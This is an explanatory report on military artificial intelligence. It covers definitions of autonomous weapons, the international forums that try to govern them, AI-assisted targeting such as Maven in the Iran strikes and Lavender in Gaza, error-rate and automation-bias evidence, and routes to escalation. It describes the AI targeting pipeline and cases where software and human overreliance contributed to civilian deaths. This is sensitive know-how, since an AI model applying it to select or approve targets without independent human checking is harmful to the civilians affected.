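# Military AI and the struggle for coherent international rules

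## What counts as military AI, and which bodies try to govern it?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose. UN documents call the subject "AI in the military domain". States have never agreed on a definition of AI itself. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives a working description that covers systems that can learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions of a kind that seems to need intelligence.

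The term "military AI" covers a wide range of uses. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, includes weapons that pick their own targets, software that advises commanders, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Governments had a similar range in mind at five regional consultations in 2024. Yasmin Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* adds electronic warfare, training and simulation, and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will fail so that mechanics can repair it first).

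Most military AI is used for tasks far removed from firing weapons. International diplomacy on military AI nevertheless began with weapons, and UNODA dates the UN General Assembly's first work on the subject as a whole only to 2024. Several of the difficulties in making rules stem from this mismatch between a broad technology and a narrow class of weapons.

### Autonomous weapons need not use AI

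An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to hit. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

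A close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun that defends a warship against missiles in their last seconds of flight. Radar tracks whatever approaches the ship, a computer checks the speed and direction of each object against preset criteria, and the gun fires on those that fit. A sailor supervises and can stop the gun but does not select the individual targets.

Nothing in that sequence requires machine learning, the technique by which software derives its behaviour from data. Engineers can write the rules by hand. A landmine is simpler still, since its sensor can be a pressure plate and its target profile is anything heavy enough to push the plate down. The American Mark 24 "Fido" torpedo, which Nature gives as an early example, used microphones to home in on German submarines from 1943. Machine learning does matter to the risks, because a weapon whose functioning changes after activation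 may behave in ways that its user cannot predict or explain. But the definition depends only on what the weapon does after someone turns it on.

Autonomy in other functions, such as steering or locking on to a target a person has already chosen, does not bring a drone under the ICRC definition either. Some weapons can fall inside or outside the definition depending on how they are used. A loitering munition, for example, is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a target turns up. According to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, either an operator on the ground or the drone's own sensors may locate that target, and the weapon is acting autonomously in the relevant sense only when the sensors do.

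Diplomats in Geneva use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). They discuss these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on its own description, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The description covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". The ICRC's definition does not require loss of life, so it covers a gun that shoots down unmanned missiles more clearly than the Geneva description does.

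UNODA still says that no commonly agreed definition exists. That remains correct as a matter of binding law, since the September text is a step towards an instrument and creates no obligations by itself. Türkiye accepted the text but said for the record that the description leaves future understandings open, according to an automatic UN transcript.

### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve. It is not itself a weapon.

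The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) traces it to Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started with Google in 2017. The project used convolutional neural networks, a form of machine learning well suited to images, to sort through large quantities of battlefield data and recognise and classify possible targets. The data company Palantir later took over the project, and the resulting system now has a leading place in NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme. The software can find and label a target such as a vehicle, but a person decides whether to attack it.

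So a landmine without a computer in it is an autonomous weapon, while Maven, which runs on machine learning, is not a weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover the mine, unless its drafters made an exception, but not Maven. Yet the ICRC lists decision support such as Maven among the three military uses of AI that worry it most, partly because people may rely too heavily on the software's output.

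The border between the two categories is also less firm than the definitions suggest. In a modern network, one sensor may detect an object, a separate program may determine whether it is a target, and a weapon somewhere else may fire, with the parts changing roles from one attack to the next. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. Sari argues that, read literally, this could cover equipment that is neither a weapon nor part of one, merely because it can feed data to an autonomous weapon. The chair of the expert group said that the new words meant the same as the old ones and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari's reading fits the wording better, because a weather station can operate together with a missile battery that would fire just as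 well without it. States don't have to settle the point until they turn the text into an instrument.

### Human control

Human control over the use of force means that a person exercises judgement and can intervene. Before a weapon is activated, a commander can limit the type of target, the area and the length of time it operates. Afterwards, an operator can watch and call off an attack. Military writers describe a human as "in the loop" if they must approve each strike, "on the loop" if they can stop one, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither.

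Armed forces already apply many such limits. The ICRC notes that they typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are an exception. The ICRC wants to make such limits compulsory. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to confine autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to prohibit those that target people.

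Governments agree that human control matters but disagree about how much to require. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control was an important element in complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches". Both statements appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia, Austria and Türkiye had just joined the consensus on a text, which Türkiye understood as not requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

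### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all these systems. It requires fighters to distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. States argue about whether to add to this law, and in what form.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A state that breaks it violates international law, and other states can demand that it stop and repair the damage. Most of the CCW's substance is in separate protocols, each on a type of weapon, such as Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the CCW parties that chose to accept it, and the others could remain in the convention.

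Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget, so no state breaks the law simply by ignoring one. They still have some legal weight, because the International Court of Justice has accepted that they can be evidence of what states regard as law. They also prompt further work. The Assembly's first resolution on military AI, 79/239, led to a report by the Secretary-General, and Computer Weekly reported that an earlier text on autonomous weapons asked the Secretary-General to invite views from researchers, industry, civil society and the ICRC.

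A political declaration has even less legal force. It is a statement of what governments intend to do, and each government decides whether to endorse it. The main example here is the Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023 to promote responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Endorsement needs no parliamentary vote, so a declaration can be produced quickly, but a later government can abandon it just as quickly. A government that ignores it faces political embarrassment.

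Mishra and colleagues found that no global agreement regulated military AI as of November 2025, although there were several overlapping non-binding frameworks. This was still true a year later. By then, states had agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it would be binding.

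### Consensus and majority voting

Consensus means that a decision passes if no participating state objects. A government that dislikes a decision can stay silent and let it pass, but any one state can block it.

The CCW decides by consensus at every stage. The mandate in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) required the expert group to formulate its proposals and adopt its report by consensus, and the review conference then took up the matter under the same rule. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to prevent a treaty mandate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST, which would be a comfortable majority in a body of 128. Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", the conference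 president said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and delegates settled on "elaborate".

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, passes draft resolutions by majority vote. The full Assembly then adopts them, with a two-thirds majority required for important questions. A state can be outvoted on a resolution but is free to disregard it, since it is only a recommendation. That freedom is much of the reason the Assembly can move faster than the CCW.

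The Security Council has fifteen members, and a decision needs nine votes in favour. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto one on a matter of substance. The Council's decisions can bind every UN member, including those not on the Council.

Outside these bodies, states often proceed without a collective decision. At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a government that dislikes the final document can decline to endorse it but cannot stop the others from endorsing it. Endorsement creates no legal duty.

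### The main forums

The table lists the six bodies and processes that come up most often in the debate. They differ in subject as well as membership. The CCW talks deal with lethal autonomous weapons, whether or not they use AI, while REAIM and the Political Declaration deal with military AI in general. The General Assembly covers both subjects, but mostly in separate processes. UNODA notes that the Secretary-General's report on military AI focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

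| Forum | Members | Scope | Decision rule | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states parties; other states and organisations can observe | Conventional weapons; in the GGE, lethal autonomous weapons | Consensus | Expert reports and, if parties agree, binding protocols |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Any question of peace and security, including autonomous weapons and military AI | Majority; two thirds on important questions | Recommendations and requests for reports; can start treaty talks |
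| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Threats to international peace and security | Nine votes and no veto | Debates, statements and resolutions, some of them binding |
| REAIM | Open to states, companies, researchers and civil society | Military AI in general | No vote; each state chooses whether to endorse | Non-binding summit documents |
| Political Declaration | States that endorse it | Military use of AI and autonomy | Each state decides for itself | Non-binding commitments |
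| UNIDIR | No member states; a research institute within the UN | Disarmament and security | Takes no decisions for states | Research, advice and workshops |

UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, does not make rules, but during the expert group's last session in 2026 it ran workshops in which delegates applied IHL to realistic battlefield scenarios, according to UNODA's meeting programme. The CCW brings together the leading military powers and their critics. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine took part in the November 2025 meeting of its parties, and Stop Killer Robots attended, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties.

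### Timeline, 2013 to November 2026

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, record the early steps in Geneva.

- **November 2013:** CCW parties agree to begin discussions on autonomous weapons.
- **December 2016:** The CCW's Fifth Review Conference establishes the GGE.
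- **November 2019:** CCW parties endorse eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons.
- **February 2023:** The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit, and the United States launches the Political Declaration.
- **December 2023:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
- **September 2024:** South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit in Seoul.
- **24 December 2024:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI in the military domain.
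- **February 2026:** Spain hosts the third REAIM summit in A Coruña.
- **4 September 2026:** The GGE adopts, by consensus, a set of elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.
- **21 November 2026:** The CCW's Seventh Review Conference gives the GGE two years to elaborate an instrument.

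## What do armed forces use AI for now?

Armed forces use AI for many purposes, the most disputed of which is helping to choose and strike targets. They use it there mainly as decision support, but in Ukraine some drones carry software that takes over in the last seconds of flight.

### From sensor to strike

The fullest public account of an AI-supported targeting process is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished documents from Palantir.

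Drones and satellites photograph the area, while other sensors pick up radar and radio signals. In 2024 US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven. People can't look through this much material by hand. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Errors at this stage are mostly missing or outdated data. For example, a sharp picture may show a building as it was ten years ago.

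Computer-vision software learns from example images what a launcher looks like, then searches new pictures and draws a yellow box around anything similar. It may miss a launcher under a net or put a box around a fuel truck. It also tends to do worse in surroundings unlike those in its training images, a weakness engineers call brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

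An AI system can correctly detect a vehicle and still lead forces to attack the wrong people, because the detection doesn't establish whether the occupants are fighters. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the conflict monitor Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

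The next step is fusion, in which Maven puts the detection on a map together with intercepted communications, earlier reports, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Fusion saves much of that labour, but it can make two reports from the same source look as if they independently confirm each other. The map also leaves out records in databases that nobody has connected to Maven.

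Nomination puts the launcher on a list of proposed targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The software also compares the distance, fuel and time to target of the aircraft and missiles that could carry out the strike. The ranking depends on what users ask for. If they ask for as many military targets as possible, the system will produce a long list whether or not hitting those targets helps to win the war.

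People then review the proposal. For planned strikes at CENTCOM, an intelligence directorate keeps the target database and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools, a "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be (Defense One, 2026). US policy requires humans to select every target. A reviewer who doubts that the truck is a launcher can reject the proposal or, if there is time, ask for another look.

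After approval, an aircraft or missile attacks. The truck may have driven off by then, but a shorter delay makes that less likely. Drones or satellites then photograph the damage, and Maven can process the assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. The photographs can show a collapsed roof but often not who was under it. If analysts record a mistaken strike as a success, nobody learns from it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision.

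### Maven in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. A White House count of 8 April put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that these cut work that took hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he named no systems. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, publicly described how Maven identifies targets and matches them with weapons, and Klare reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it in this campaign. Maven's use is therefore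 well established, but it is unclear how well it performed because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on that to Al-Monitor (2026).

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which probably overstates the software's effect. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper put the campaign at nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons may measure different things, but if American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the software can hardly explain a tenfold gain. The number of aircraft and missiles within reach also limits how many targets a force can hit.

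On the first morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. AP (2026) reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media give higher figures. The school was in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of the base until it was converted more than a decade earlier. A US official told AP that one analyst had identified it as a school about seven years before the strike, but the people who developed the targets did not know.

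AI's role is less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human mistakes. By September, Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI was one cause, along with poor intelligence and old images, according to American reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The analyst's note from 2019 was in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

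These accounts are consistent. Some people let a record go out of date, and others relied on software to detect the error. Bloomberg went further and reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In June, President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

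### Drones that finish the attack themselves in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually steers by watching video from its camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy, so the drone crashes or misses. With automated final guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the signal disappears.

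In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The figures come from battlefield use rather than a controlled trial, and crew skill may explain part of the improvement if skilled crews receive the better drones first. In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

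A drone that guides itself to a target its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, but its guidance can still switch from a tank to a similar shape beside it. A pilot who has lost the video cannot call the drone back. If the pilot has marked the wrong vehicle, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit that vehicle.

Some drones may already attack targets without an operator. In October 2023 the developer of the Ukrainian Saker Scout told New Scientist that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out such attacks on a small scale. That claim rests on the company's word. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Scout as deployed, and describe Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, as reportedly having autonomous targeting. Public footage seldom settles such claims, since a strike looks the same whether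 a pilot or a program chose the target.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. In early November 2023, the military said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in 27 days and that the system had helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that the system generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas intelligence staff had once produced about 50 a year.

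The allegations about a second system, Lavender, are more serious. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point had flagged up to 37,000 of them. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. The errors included police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a name or a phone with a militant.

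In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called such systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

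The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk that the Guardian later found, in which a data-science commander from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find new members of armed groups in Gaza. The talk supports the claim that Israel had such a tool, but it is not evidence of the 20-second reviews, for which the main evidence is the officers' testimony. Mishra and colleagues credit Lavender and the Gospel with "high-precision targeting" but give no measurements to support it.

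### Language models, and what armed forces are building next

Besides computer vision, which detects objects in images, Maven uses large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. According to CSIS, an analyst can ask a model questions in ordinary language, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or get suggestions for a course of action. An unnamed official at the agency that supplies Maven's image analysis said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the measurements behind those figures.

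Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran campaign. Press accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Washington Post, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, wrote that Maven "powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets. The accounts may differ mostly in wording, because a model that sorts and summarises possible targets affects which ones a commander sees first. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a contract dispute, and other companies have agreed to provide models for classified networks.

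Language models can introduce new errors. They can state things that no source supports, and a short summary may leave out the date of a report. A reader who sees "naval base" without "as of 2013" has no reason to check whether the base is still there.

China's armed forces are pursuing similar uses under the name "intelligentization", which the government adopted in 2020 as part of its plan to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Mishra and colleagues describe how researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Reuters reported in 2025 that the researchers claimed to assess 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Two other Chinese systems had reached the demonstration stage by 2024, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. ChatBIT is a military chatbot that Chinese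 researchers built on an open model from the American company Meta, and the Jetank is an aircraft designed to release swarms of drones. None of this shows how the systems would perform in a war, and China has no recent combat record comparable to those of the United States, Israel or Ukraine.

The United States is turning Maven into a permanent programme. A memo in March 2026 made it a "program of record", with its own place in the defence budget, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. CENTCOM has also announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

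The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts together. The command is not yet operating, but an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to start, as DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Why commanders want it

Speed can save the lives of a force's own troops. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This may give a crew flying towards a missile battery time to turn away before being hit. A missile launcher that can move within minutes also threatens everyone in range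 until someone finds it.

AI saves staff as well as time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the main targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Mistakes in an exercise don't have real consequences, but even a much smaller gain would free many analysts for checking.

The main argument that military AI can protect civilians is that it makes attacks more precise. Better guidance means fewer stray warheads, and Mishra and colleagues describe tools that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the markings on humanitarian sites. Software also doesn't get tired or frightened. In 1988, long before such systems existed, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and killed 290 people.

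Armed forces may not be using the technology in this way. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there that year, and it keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the increase can't be attributed to the software. But it counts against any claim that AI by itself makes war safer for civilians.

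Speed did not settle the war in Iran either. By July, according to Axios, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still striking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong targets

Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants. It detects 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

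- Combatants flagged: 90% of 1,000, or 900.
- Civilians flagged: 1% of 99,000, or 990.

The system classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, but 52% of the 1,890 people it flags are civilians. Civilians outnumber combatants 99 to 1, so the 1% of civilians it wrongly flags outnumber the combatants it correctly flags. Statisticians call the proportion of combatants in the population the base rate. If only 100 of the 100,000 people were combatants, the same system would flag 90 of them and 999 civilians, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

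Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. With 1,000 combatants and an error rate of 0.1% among civilians, the system would flag 99 civilians alongside the 900 combatants. But to know the error rate, an army needs a reliable way to identify combatants in the place where it is fighting, and it seldom has one, which is why it needs the system.

"90% accurate" can therefore mean different things. In the example, the system finds 90% of combatants. The figure that +972 reported for Lavender seems to be the share of flagged people who belonged to an armed group. Applied to 37,000 names, it would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The figure also doesn't show whether everyone with a link to Hamas was a combatant, which is partly a legal question.

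### What human review can correct

Review is meant to remove these errors, but it can leave many in place. If analysts examine all 1,890 people and reject half of the civilians and, by mistake, 5% of the combatants, they approve 855 combatants and 495 civilians. More than a third of the approved targets are then still civilians. Reviewing everyone takes ten and a half hours at 20 seconds per person and 315 hours at ten minutes per person. The longer review is possible with enough staff, but it removes much of the speed that made the system attractive.

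Reviewers may also give too much weight to the machine's recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without one missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about two times in three, although reliable instruments showed otherwise. The missed events resemble what investigators found at CENTCOM, where staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound.

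In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a military one. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

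In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to this. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After participants made a first choice, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and participants could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the way the AI was described also made a difference.

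None of these participants was a targeting officer approving a real strike. Professionals have training and legal duties, which should help, but they also have less time and are more tired. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving officers from distrust to overconfidence.

Even a careful reviewer can correct only the errors that the available information reveals. An officer who opened the Minab file and saw the site listed as military in the main database had nothing on the screen to contradict it. Checking the same record again would not have saved the school, but checking a recent photograph might have. To be useful, a reviewer needs a separate source of information, time to consult it and the authority to stop the strike.

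CENTCOM has tightened its procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could work, because software is well suited to comparing old database entries with new satellite images, and the school's football pitch was visible from space eight years before the attack. But somebody still has to follow up the mismatches, and Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026) reported that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one by July.

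## How could AI make war more likely or harder to contain?

The mistaken strikes and misidentified targets described so far happened in wars that had already begun. AI could also affect whether a war starts and how far it spreads. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, distinguishes three kinds of escalation. A government may escalate deliberately, or inadvertently by crossing a line without realising how its opponent would react. Escalation may also be accidental, when someone makes a mistake or acts without authority.

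Nobody has shown that AI has caused a war. The case for worrying rests on reasoning about incentives, a few incidents and a growing number of simulations.

### Less time to decide

Suppose software lets one army find and attack targets in minutes rather than hours. Its opponent could lose much of its force before responding, so the opponent speeds up too or prepares its response in advance. Both governments then have less time to check a report, consult allies or call each other. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that leaders could feel compelled to strike first. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 linked faster combat decisions to unintended escalation.

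There is good evidence for the first step, since American commanders say that AI cut some targeting work from hours to seconds. The later steps are mostly conjecture. The war with Iran doesn't support them, because the United States and Israel started it deliberately.

Faster analysis can also leave more time for thought. If staff need ten minutes instead of two hours to work out what a troop movement means, a president can use the time saved for diplomacy. This argument is persuasive for a crisis that unfolds over days, but much less so for a missile attack, where the flight time limits how long leaders have to decide. Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, that may be only minutes.

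### Misread signals

Suppose a country moves missile units for an exercise. Its rival's software, trained on earlier build-ups, classifies the movement as preparation for an attack, so the rival raises its alert level. The first country's software detects the higher alert and recommends one in return. Each recommendation may look reasonable to the officer who receives it, even though neither government wants a war. According to SIPRI, a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may also bias an officer towards acting.

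No known war has started through such a loop, but machines have misidentified aircraft even under human supervision. American Patriot air-defence systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). The case shows how an error can get past an operator, but because the aircraft were friendly, it doesn't show how two hostile systems would interact.

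AI can also produce false signals. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, fake audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US military research centre, argues that such material could easily have prolonged the conflict. But the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, the same day the clips circulated.

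Better information can also calm a crisis. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing arguing that better reconnaissance can help by giving leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. A government that can see its rival's bombers parked as usual has less reason to fear an attack, but the same images could also help it target those bombers.

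### A lower expected cost of using force

In a simple model, a government attacks if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Suppose it values victory at 100, thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, and puts the cost of fighting at 60. The expected gain is 50, so the government expects attacking to leave it 10 worse off. If drones replace pilots and the cost falls to 40, it expects to be 10 better off. The same is true if the cost stays at 60 but AI convinces the government that its chance of winning is 70%.

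SIPRI considers escalation especially likely if AI makes an attack look more effective, to the attacker or to its adversary. That belief can lead to war even if it is wrong. Direct evidence that it has led a government to war is lacking, partly because governments have many reasons for fighting and seldom publish their estimates.

Defenders can buy drones too and use them to increase an attacker's losses, as Ukraine has done against Russian advances. Having fewer troops at risk can also make it easier to hold back. After Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. That decision would have been harder to defend at home if a crew had died.

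Governments may send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot, so uncrewed systems could make clashes more frequent. They could also make each clash less likely to escalate. Which effect is larger is an open question.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

A country has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This discourages a first strike, because the attacker would suffer too. Many countries protect their weapons by hiding them on submarines or moving them around on trucks.

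Software that searches satellite images for truck-mounted launchers can look for nuclear ones as easily as conventional ones. If a government thinks its rival can find its launchers, it may disperse them, put them on higher alert or let local commanders fire them. All three measures make the weapons harder to destroy, but the last two also make a mistaken launch more likely. In a severe crisis, the government may use its weapons for fear of losing them.

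Some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap analysts call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of forces. The attacker might only want an advantage in a conventional war, but the victim could respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

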